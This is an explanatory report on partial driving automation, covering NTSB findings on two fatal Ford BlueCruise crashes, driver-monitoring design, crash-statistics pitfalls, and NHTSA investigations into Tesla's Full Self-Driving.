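For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB listed the effects of alcohol on the driver as the first cause, possibly worsened by cannabis, followed by distraction from overreliance and misuse. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limit function with BlueCruise, which let her drive that fast through a work zone. The NTSB did not list the late detection of the Elantra among the causes, although it listed a similar failure for San Antonio.

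In a press release, the NTSB (2026) said that overreliance had contributed to both crashes but did not mention alcohol. Anyone who read only the release could easily miss that the Philadelphia crash involved alcohol as well as misplaced trust.

Ford took part in both investigations and decoded much of the data. Its main defence, which it also gave for emergency braking in general, was that current sensors could not be expected to handle such situations. The NTSB largely accepted this.

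The NTSB was more critical of Ford's choices around those limits. It asked Ford to make emergency braking compulsory whenever BlueCruise is on, reduce how far drivers can exceed the speed limit, and improve the driver monitoring. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them, and these recommendations cover only new vehicles, not the Mach-Es already on the road.

The speed recommendation would also have to be strict to help much. If Ford had made the existing function mandatory, the Philadelphia car could still have been traveling at 65 mph, with about four fifths of the kinetic energy it had at 72 mph.

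### Earlier crashes and a late warning in China

The NTSB had investigated four earlier crashes of partly automated cars, all Teslas, and each time it found that the driver had been inattentive because they relied too much on the automation.

The first was near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, where a car using Tesla's Autopilot hit a semitrailer truck that was crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. Tesla's system at the time monitored the driver's attention by sensing the force of their hands on the wheel, which it detected for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time.

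In March 2018, an SUV on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a concrete barrier. The driver had been playing a game on his phone. Two other cars crashed, one into a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California, in 2018, and the other into a semitrailer truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

These crashes involved different hazards and two very different designs. Autopilot let drivers use it on roads it was not meant for and checked only whether their hands were on the wheel, while hands-free BlueCruise was limited to approved highways and checked whether drivers were looking at the road. Ford already had two safeguards that the NTSB had urged other carmakers to adopt after the Williston crash. These prevented some kinds of misuse, but both Ford drivers still stopped watching the road.

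In a March 2025 crash in China, the car warned its driver too late. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself along an expressway at night when it reached a work zone that closed its lane. By Xiaomi's account, the car detected the obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow, and the driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier within seconds. Three people died.

The driver in that crash did respond, so ignoring the car does not fully explain it. At expressway speed, a driver who gets only a few seconds' warning can take control and still not have room to stop.

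### Why investigations cannot show how often this happens

Most people using these systems may watch the road, even though six NTSB investigations each involved an inattentive driver. The invented figures below show how. Suppose the automation fails dangerously 1,000 times, and nine in ten drivers are watching when it does.

| Driver at the moment of failure | Failures | Share that end in a crash | Crashes |
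|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Not watching | 100 | 50% | 50 |

An investigator who studied only the 59 crashes would find an inattentive driver in 50 of them, or 85%, even though 90% of all drivers were paying attention. The investigator would miss the 891 attentive drivers who braked in time, because they did not crash.

The NTSB also chooses which crashes to examine, and it tends to pick ones that are fatal or raise a new safety question. Its investigations are very good evidence that a particular chain of events can lead to a crash, such as a driver glancing up every second or two and never seeing a car that has been in view for 12 seconds, but they don't show how common such events are. That requires counting crashes and comparing them with the distance driven.

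### What US crash reports leave out

The United States has a partial national count of crashes involving Level 2 systems. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow.

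By December 2025, according to the NTSB, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine carmakers had reported fewer than ten each.

These numbers reflect how companies learn of crashes more than how safe their cars are. A carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly to its maker. Without telematics, Tesla would have reported about 415 crashes, assuming it had not learned of the others in some other way. That is about twelve times Ford's count, down from about seventy times. Tesla would still be expected to report more crashes than Ford because it has many more such cars in use.

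Ford's telematics did not report whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee monitoring an online owners' forum saw a post by the driver. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called because a state police officer had asked the agency about BlueCruise.

The Philadelphia car started an emergency call two seconds after the impact, and Ford's records contained data from that call. But the data did not show whether BlueCruise had been on, so nothing marked the crash as one Ford had to report.

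Sixteen of Ford's 35 reports came from drivers or their representatives. Two list telematics as the source, but one of those concerned a test of a system still in development, and in the other, according to its description, the driver told Ford about the crash. A crash can easily go uncounted if the driver dies, says nothing or doesn't know which mode the car was in.

The police usually can't tell whether a car's automation was on, because US rules on crash recorders don't require the car to store that information. In late 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add automation to the required data, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on in these two crashes. The European Union already requires new cars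 to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems.

Even complete crash reports would not give a crash rate, because carmakers do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles people drive with the systems on. The NTSB asked for this mileage reporting in 2017. In 2026 it classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable, closed the request and replaced it with a narrower one about what cars must record. The new recommendations would improve the count of crashes, but they do not include mileage reporting.

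### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Comparing cars with and without partial automation is one way around the missing mileage. In *Convenience or Safety System?*, which the NTSB summarises, Cicchino (2024) of IIHS compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had partial automation against the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warning. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, Cicchino found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation and concluded that it is a convenience feature, not a safety feature.

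This design counts all of a car's crashes, so a system can't look safe merely because people use it on safe roads. It also separates the effect of partial automation from that of emergency braking, which buyers can have without automatic steering.

Its weakness is that it dilutes any effect. Suppose drivers use partial automation on the stretches of road where 10% of their crashes would otherwise happen, and it prevents 30% of those crashes. Total crashes fall by only 3%, which could easily be lost among the ordinary differences between models and owners. A 30% increase in crashes on those stretches could be just as hard to detect.

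So the result is good evidence that buying a car with partial automation doesn't make a driver much safer overall, but weak evidence about what happens while the system is on. Because the cars were early models, we can also learn little from the result about newer hands-free systems.

### Ford's billion hands-free miles

Ford's customers have driven a billion miles hands-free. At the US average of a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, that distance would include about eleven fatal crashes. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported three with Level 2 systems in use, the two Mach-E crashes and one involving a 2021 F-150 pickup. Taken at face value, these figures make BlueCruise nearly four times as safe as ordinary driving.

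That comparison is badly misleading, mainly because of where the miles were driven. Ford allows hands-free driving only on approved limited-access highways, which are among the safest roads per mile, whoever is driving. The average for all roads includes city streets, rural two-lane roads and other roads that the map excludes.

The table uses invented figures to show how far this can distort the result.

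| Driving | Miles | Fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, approved highways | 30 billion | 150 | 0.5 |
| By hand, other roads | 70 billion | 1,050 | 1.5 |
| By hand, all roads | 100 billion | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Hands-free, approved highways | 1 billion | 6 | 0.6 |

In this example, the hands-free system's fatal crash rate is half the average for all roads, but it is 20% higher than the rate for driving by hand on the highways where people use the system. A company could truthfully publish the first comparison even while its system was causing more deaths than driving by hand would.

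Other differences also make automation look safer in crash comparisons. Drivers in the Salt Lake City study used automation less in difficult conditions, so they drove more of the harder miles by hand. Cars with BlueCruise are newer than the average car on the road and have better brakes and airbags.

The count of three fatal crashes is uncertain. Ford may not know of every crash, and its reports cover hands-on as well as hands-free driving, over a period that may not match the billion miles. The count is also so small that, even with perfect reporting, chance could produce it if the expected number were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8.

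Drivers were supposed to be watching throughout the billion hands-free miles, and they presumably braked or steered many times when the car did not. The total includes those miles, so it also can't be read as a billion miles of the car managing alone, and it doesn't show how often drivers had to step in.

A fair test would compare hands-free driving with manual driving on the same highways, in similar cars and conditions. It would need a great deal of driving. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles from a known rate of 0.5, at the usual 95% confidence, the distance M in hundreds of millions of miles must be about

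M ≈ (1.96√0.5 + 0.84√0.6)² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 415

or over 40 billion miles. At a billion miles every five years, this would take two centuries.

Less serious crashes are much more common, so counting them would give an answer far sooner. Ford is well placed to do this because one of its data programmes already records, second by second, how participating cars travel on approved highways and whether BlueCruise is on. The programme also covers manual driving on those roads, providing the comparison that the billion-mile figure lacks. However, according to the NTSB, Ford did not design the programme to capture crashes, and it does not record whether an airbag has gone off.

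## Monitoring the driver and designing for engagement

Ford's monitoring system classified both BlueCruise drivers as attentive in the five seconds before they crashed, although one was mostly looking at a screen and the other was probably looking at a phone. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told NHTSA its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Both claims may be true, but if so, the design is at fault, because a driver monitor is meant to detect inattention.

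A monitor can measure only what the driver's hands, eyes and head are doing. The car has to infer from this whether the driver has understood the road ahead, and it can be wrong.

### What each monitor measures

The older method of monitoring drivers uses a sensor that measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates new cars for safety. Its *Safe Driving* protocol classes this method as indirect monitoring because no sensor observes the driver. It counts a camera aimed at the driver's face as direct monitoring.

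Torque is a poor measure of whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, since a driver can hold the wheel without turning it. Even when the sensor detects a hand, it doesn't measure where the driver is looking.

Ford's camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software sorts the direction of gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, side windows, central screen and footwells. According to the NTSB, the system counts drivers as attentive only when they are looking toward the windscreen. Gaze is a much closer measure of attention than torque on the steering wheel. But a driver facing the windscreen may be daydreaming, or may see a stalled car and expect the automation to brake for it.

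| Monitor | What it measures | What the car infers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Turning force on the wheel | The driver's hands are on the wheel | Eyes off the road |
| Driver camera | Direction of eyes and head | The driver is watching the road | A hazard the driver has not noticed or understood |
| Steering pattern | Variation in the driver's own steering | The driver is alert or drowsy | Everything while the car steers |

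The Mach-E's drowsiness monitor is a separate Ford feature called Driver Alert System. It works only when the driver steers by hand, and Ford did not design the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment. The Mach-E therefore has no drowsiness monitor when the automation is steering, which is when the driver has the least to do.

According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a Democratic member of Congress called on the US car-safety regulator in September 2026 to address misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, including by drivers who fall asleep.

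### From the first alert to a controlled stop

If the driver of a Mach-E travelling hands-free at 75 mph starts reading something on the instrument panel, a warning appears there after five seconds, when the car has covered about 168 metres. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a chime three seconds later, having covered about 268 metres in total. A driver looking anywhere else off the road gets the warning and the chime together after five seconds.

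If the driver ignores these alerts, the car adds a continuous sound and then a signal the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes, slowing to 10 km/h if it can detect the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or stopping if it cannot detect the lines.

In the hands-required mode, the car also checks for torque on the wheel. It gives its first visual warning after 15 seconds without torque, during which a car at 75 mph travels half a kilometre.

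A car travelling at 10 km/h on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind, as is a Level 3 car that stops in its lane.

The first alert can easily come too late. The stopped car in Philadelphia would have come into view about 160 metres away. A driver doing 75 mph who looked down at that moment would hit it just before the alert sounded at five seconds. If the alert sounded at three seconds instead, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked firmly would still hit the car at about 70 mph.

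An alert can therefore save drivers only if it sounds while the hazard is still far enough away for them to react. Any larger benefit has to come from teaching drivers to take fewer long glances off the road.

### Why the reset rule matters

To earn Euro NCAP's top ratings, a car must meet stricter requirements than Ford's five-second limit and 0.2-second reset. According to the NTSB, the car must respond when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or when repeated glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. That count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must also detect phone use.

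The NTSB cites the October 2025 version of these requirements. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) updated them in July, so some details may have changed.

The table applies the rules to three invented drivers who each repeat the same pattern of glances. The third rule is hypothetical and combines Euro NCAP's 10-second total with Ford's short reset.

| Rule | 4 s away, 1 s on the road | 2 s away, 1 s on the road | 2 s away, 2 s on the road |
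|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s continuous, 0.2 s reset (Ford) | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| 3 s continuous (Euro NCAP) | Alert at 3 s | No alert | No alert |
| 10 s in 30 s, 0.2 s reset | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| 10 s in 30 s, 2 s reset (Euro NCAP) | Alert at 12 s | Alert at 14 s | No alert |

The second driver looks away two thirds of the time, but never long enough at once to exceed either continuous limit. Adding up the glances away detects this driver only if resetting the total requires a long look at the road. If 0.2 seconds is enough, every glance at the road returns the total to zero, so it never exceeds two seconds.

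The third driver looks away half the time and gets no alert under any of the rules. This pattern is still much safer, because two full seconds give a driver a fair chance of noticing that a car ahead isn't moving.

In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have triggered the driver's last alert at least two seconds earlier, about ten seconds before impact instead of eight. The earlier alert might have helped, but the one he got already left him time to stop.

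### What drivers learn from warnings

The most detailed evidence on attention reminders comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), which studied 14 people with no experience of partial automation who used Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot checked for torque on the steering wheel. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with it on and set off 3,858 warnings, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024).

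On average, drivers received a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. They took around three seconds to respond, usually by nudging the wheel.

Drivers learned to respond to the warnings faster, so fewer warnings escalated in the second half of the study. But they spent more time doing other things and looking away from the road, and they set off more first warnings as the weeks went by. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the longer drivers used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert stopped.

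The drivers had learned that the sensor required a small movement of the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, made much the same point to The Star, saying that people trained to think attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

Many of the warnings were also of doubtful value. According to Electronics360, the driver had one hand on the wheel in about half the cases but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Some of these drivers may have been watching the road, in which case nudging the wheel was a sensible way to stop an unnecessary alert.

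The study had no comparison group driving without reminders, so it can't show that reminders fail. Without them, the drivers might have become distracted even faster. IIHS also says the effect on safety is hard to measure. Longer lapses of attention raise crash risk, but short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

A camera should encourage a better habit than a torque sensor, because the easiest way to pass the camera's check is to look up. But if a glance of 0.2 seconds is enough, drivers may learn to look up for only that long.

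### Locking drivers out

Some systems go further and switch off for drivers who keep ignoring warnings. This lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention.

In the 2021 survey of regular users, around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners said their system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not restart, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Even with these lockouts, many users of both systems were still comfortable not watching the road. Fleet Management Weekly's *Many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* (2022) reports that a slim majority of the owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. After the interviewers explained the purpose of lockouts, however, most people in the survey agreed that they would feel safer with them.

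Warnings are also of little use if drivers can turn them down. Tesla recalled over two million US vehicles in December 2023, after NHTSA found that Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse. To fix this, Tesla added more alerts through a software update. According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, NHTSA later found some of the changes were optional and that drivers could reverse them.

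### Letting the driver steer too

Another approach gives the driver something to do. In cooperative or shared steering, as in Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, the automation keeps helping while the driver makes small corrections within the lane. Ford's BlueCruise also allows this, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Human Drivers in Self-Driving Vehicles Need Nudges* (2024), but Super Cruise, like Autopilot, stops steering when the driver turns the wheel.

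Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose research the NTSB summarises, studied what happens when a system yields to a lighter touch on the steering wheel. The car then follows the centre of the lane less precisely, and the driver can feel it wander. This shows drivers that the automation is imperfect, which discourages overreliance and helps to keep them involved. The approach works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it does not help hands-free drivers.

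Owners' accounts fit this idea. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free in tense situations, such as overtaking a weaving trailer.

These results are owners' answers to questions about imagined situations, but AutoConnectedCar and Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* report them as if researchers had seen what drivers did with their hands. Most owners also believed that their own system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the steering itself, and Ford and Nissan buyers may just be more cautious.

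George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested shared steering. Their 24 volunteers used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road and had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. On every automated drive, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist.

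Under shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. Under traded control, even a light turn of the wheel gave the driver sole charge of the steering. The automation took over again once the driver had let go for more than a second. Each volunteer did four drives in each mode.

Drivers responded sooner to the failure under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also kept a longer time to collision, but only by about 0.35 standard deviations. The second result is more trustworthy because the researchers timed responses differently in the two modes. Under shared control, they counted a response from the moment the driver and the automation pushed against each other, which may happen as soon as the wheel moves under a driver's steady grip.

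Shared control had a cost as well. Some drivers said the automation resisted their steering, and this made them feel less in control.

George and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that neither version of the steering was state of the art. The volunteers, aged 23 to 36, knew that the system might cause a collision, and it failed about once every 100 seconds. The experiment therefore suggests that a driver who is already steering can correct a failure sooner, but not that shared steering keeps drivers attentive through months without a failure. Both Mach-Es allowed shared steering, but neither driver was using it just before crashing.

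### Spoken messages

A car could also keep drivers informed by reading road signs aloud. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 39 drivers in a simulator. The car controlled its speed while the drivers steered, so it was at Level 1. The drivers had to take back full control when an electronic sign announced roadworks in their lane, and ignore similar signs that did not affect them.

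With text alone, drivers responded correctly at an average of 67 metres from the sign. When the car also spoke the message, they responded at 158 metres and made slightly fewer errors. At 110 km/h, the speed limit on the straight sections, the extra distance gave them about three more seconds.

Much of this gain came from timing. The spoken message began 250 metres before the sign, before drivers could read it. A real car could do the same only if a map or a roadside transmitter supplied the message in advance. That is feasible for planned roadworks, but not for a car that has just stalled ahead.

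The evidence that speech kept drivers alert is weaker. The researchers also asked drivers to brake when the car ahead showed a sustained brake light. Drivers did this equally well with and without spoken messages, and reported just as much mind-wandering. Drivers who had the spoken version first responded faster throughout, at 1.8 seconds compared with 2.15, which Pi-Ruano and colleagues interpret as a lasting boost to alertness. But the two groups already differed in their tendency to mind-wander before the experiment, which could explain the gap.

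### Slower driving in work zones

Lower speeds help even if the driver pays no more attention. The NTSB considers slowing down in work zones a sensible response to a more complex road, but BlueCruise did not do so.

At 72 mph, a car travels about 161 metres while the driver looks away for five seconds. At 45 mph, the posted limit in the Philadelphia work zone, it travels about 101 metres. Alerting the driver after three seconds instead of five has nearly the same effect, cutting the distance at 72 mph to 97 metres. Slowing down also shortens the braking distance and makes any crash less severe, which a quicker alert does not do.

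A carmaker could make both changes apply wherever the camera or a road authority's data feed identifies a work zone. The system could also return steering to the driver, but this would demand more of the driver just as the road became harder to drive.

### What regulators and testers ask for

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making driver monitoring compulsory. Since 2024 it has required new models to include a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, and in July 2026 it extended the rule to all new cars. The system must work during both manual driving and partial automation.

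UN Regulation 171, which sets international requirements for Level 2 systems, also requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement. China published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in 2025 that covers driver monitoring too.

Euro NCAP's stricter thresholds are not law, and the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating as voluntary. A carmaker can ignore it and still sell the car, but would give up a top score that helps sales. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has also tested how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, at speeds of up to 130 km/h in its current protocol. NHTSA's ratings don't cover this.

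In the United States, IIHS began rating Level 2 safeguards in 2024. It checks how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether the car notices physical distraction, and how well it resists misuse. Consumer Reports has rated Level 2 systems since 2023. According to the NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, though they disagreed about some other cars. A good score relative to rivals doesn't mean that a monitor is good enough.

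The US still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. SAE International never replied, and NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that it had enough expertise to do the work alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November.

The NTSB (2026) tried again in letters dated 14 April. It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and times its alerts to limit how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, and the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing systems that keep drivers engaged. The NTSB requested replies within 90 days.

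The NTSB also repeated an earlier request that new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA missed the deadline Congress had set for a rule on such technology. The technology could have mattered more for the Philadelphia driver than any improvement in eye tracking.

Before the letters went out, Ford said publicly that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Neither statement commits Ford to any action, and the second doesn't address the criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system.

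Ford will soon have an opportunity to act. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that a second generation of BlueCruise will arrive in 2027 on the Fathom, an electric pickup, and will drive from the highway entrance to the exit while the driver watches. If it handles more of the trip smoothly, drivers will have even fewer reasons to stay involved, and monitoring them will matter more.

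### Annoyance, privacy and lost convenience

Stricter monitoring produces more alerts, some of which will interrupt drivers who are doing nothing wrong. A driver may need to look away from the windscreen to check a mirror or judge a gap before changing lanes. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a paper from Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring technology, explains that a car can allow more time for looks that are part of driving. But the places drivers look at for driving are often close to those they look at for other reasons. A system that can't tell them apart has to apply the three-second limit to both, so it gives more alerts for harmless glances.

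The company has an interest in selling more accurate cameras, but its argument is sound. Drivers who get many pointless warnings may stop taking them seriously or learn to silence them without thinking, as the Tesla drivers seem to have done. Improving the camera is better than raising the time limit, because a higher limit also lets drivers read their phones for longer.

A car can monitor its driver without sending anything to the carmaker, which makes privacy a more manageable problem. The module in the Mach-E that stores gaze data keeps only the five seconds before a crash and the one second after it, along with a single picture of the driver. It records only when BlueCruise is on and the airbag system, emergency braking or sudden braking by the driver triggers it.

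Ford's second-by-second data programme is more intrusive, because it can collect a car's location along with the alerts it gives when the driver looks away. Drivers must agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, although owners can later withdraw and keep the feature. A record of every lapse could be useful to an insurer or a court, so drivers have good reason to want limits on who sees it. Those limits could still allow the brief crash recordings, without which investigators would have known very little about either Ford driver's attention.

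Convenience is harder to preserve. People use hands-free driving to relax, and each measure that keeps them involved makes the drive less relaxing. Shared steering puts their hands back on the wheel, lower speed limits lengthen the trip, and strict camera monitoring keeps them from looking at the scenery.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its system is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention. A carmaker that relies on drivers' attention should accept some loss of comfort to keep them attentive. Some drivers would then use the automation less, but that would probably do little harm to safety, since cars with partial automation have not had lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. These drivers would still have emergency braking when driving by hand.

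## Cars that need no detailed map and cars that need no driver

BlueCruise uses a detailed stored map and needs a driver who watches the road, but the map is not the reason it needs the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on city streets and highways without a high-definition map, but it is a Level 2 system, so its driver must watch the road throughout. Waymo's driverless taxis use detailed maps and have nobody at the wheel.

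### Drawing the map while driving

A car without a high-definition map has to build its own map of the lanes as it drives. A neural network detects road features in images from cameras around the car and projects them onto a single view from above, with the car at the centre. A second part of the network converts that view into lines, each a series of points, and identifies which lanes connect. The car repeats this many times a second and keeps information from a moment earlier, so a lane line stays on the map when a truck covers it.

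The network learns by comparing its lines with correct ones. In simplified form, training reduces the average distance

(1/N) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

where pᵢ is a point the network has drawn and gᵢ is the matching point on the true line. In published research, the true lines usually come from a surveyed map. The survey is therefore still needed for training, but the car no longer depends on anyone having surveyed the road it is on.

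Chinese companies such as Huawei and XPeng have also moved away from detailed maps for city driving since 2023. City maps are expensive to make and go out of date quickly, as the rate of change in Pittsburgh suggests. Many Chinese cars have lidar as well as cameras, whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone.

A live map is least accurate far ahead, where a fast car needs it most. On a flat road, a camera at height h sees a point at distance d at an angle of about h/d below the horizon. If the camera's reading of that angle is out by a small amount δ, the estimated distance is out by

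Δd ≈ d²δ / h

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and its assumed tilt is off by a twentieth of a degree, its distance estimates will be off by about half a metre at 30 metres, 6 metres at 100 and 14 metres at 150. A bump that tilts the car has the same effect. A common research benchmark scores these networks only on the road within 30 metres of the car, a distance covered in less than a second at 75 mph. Commercial systems must work at longer range, but their makers publish little about their accuracy at that range.

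| Situation | Car with a stored map | Car that draws its map live |
|---|---|---|
| Lane repainted last week | Map is wrong until the next update | Follows the new paint if it is visible |
| Road nobody has surveyed | No hands-free driving | Can drive there |
| Bend hidden behind a truck | Has the curve in advance | Has to guess or wait |
| Thick fog or low sun | Has the lane's shape but may miss traffic | May lose both |
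| Stalled car in the lane | Sensors have to detect it | Sensors have to detect it |

A system that works on nearly every road has no geofence to stop drivers from using it on the difficult ones.

Cars that need no detailed map can still use a map. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks which version of the map data each car had at the time of an incident, and whether the data conflicted with what the car perceived. Tesla's cars can thus still have an outdated map, though a much simpler one.

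### Rare objects and a very large fleet

Tesla argues that the amount its cars drive prepares FSD for unusual hazards. In one post, it said that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, about 200 million miles a day, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare.

The first part of this is an advantage. A single driver will almost certainly never meet an object that turns up once in 100 million miles, but the fleet will meet it about twice a day. However, the network learns only from examples that people or other software have picked out and labelled correctly. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. If crashes are hard to find in the data, a mattress that a car narrowly missed will be harder to find. A new kind of object may also look nothing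 like the previous one.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The more advanced of NHTSA's two main investigations into FSD concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the investigation included nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and NHTSA was looking at six more incidents. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes the upgrade as necessary before the agency can seek a recall.

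Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and, to compensate, added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that this software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

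Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but probably not the other six.

Fog shows why the timing of the alert matters so much. If the car or its driver can see a distance S, responds in time t and brakes at a rate a, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

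v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aS)

If a car can see 50 metres ahead in fog, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is 40 mph. A car travelling at 70 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 68 mph. Handing control to the driver at the last moment would achieve almost nothing, and the driver can't see through fog either. Slowing down as soon as visibility drops does help, but the car can do this only if it detects the drop.

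Software shows more promise against glare. According to NHTSA, Tesla announced in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the loss of performance in glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it.

Radar would help the car follow moving traffic in fog, since its waves are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide and mostly pass through the fog. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but the document's contents are not public, so little can be concluded from it.

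In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road, or at a phone, can easily miss a silent yellow message. In the same letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what tests it ran. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. Ford faced the same trade-off between false stops and missed vehicles, and driving without a stored map does not remove it.

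### What Tesla told its customers

In its letter, NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. When an FSD user asked on X whether he could now text and drive, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He also shared a video of a driver making espresso in a moving car, with the seat tilted back so far that the steering wheel was out of reach.

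Tesla's website states in a footnote that FSD needs active supervision. But the posts are a worse problem than a misleading product name because they deal with specific behaviour, and a driver who followed them would text while driving in fog. NHTSA suspects similar confusion in the nine crashes, writing that the drivers may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions or that they needed to act.

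Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. The investigation appeared to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns FSD breaking traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, and puts the number of vehicles under investigation at an estimated 2,882,566. By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62.

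Most reports describe cars that either went through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In several of the red-light incidents, the car stopped completely before going through, and six red-light incidents ended in crashes. Several took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault rather than careless drivers. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that junction.

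Complaints are not verified failures, and without mileage the total doesn't show how often FSD does this. NHTSA has asked for the mileage. More interestingly, it also asks whether an attentive driver could have stepped in at all.

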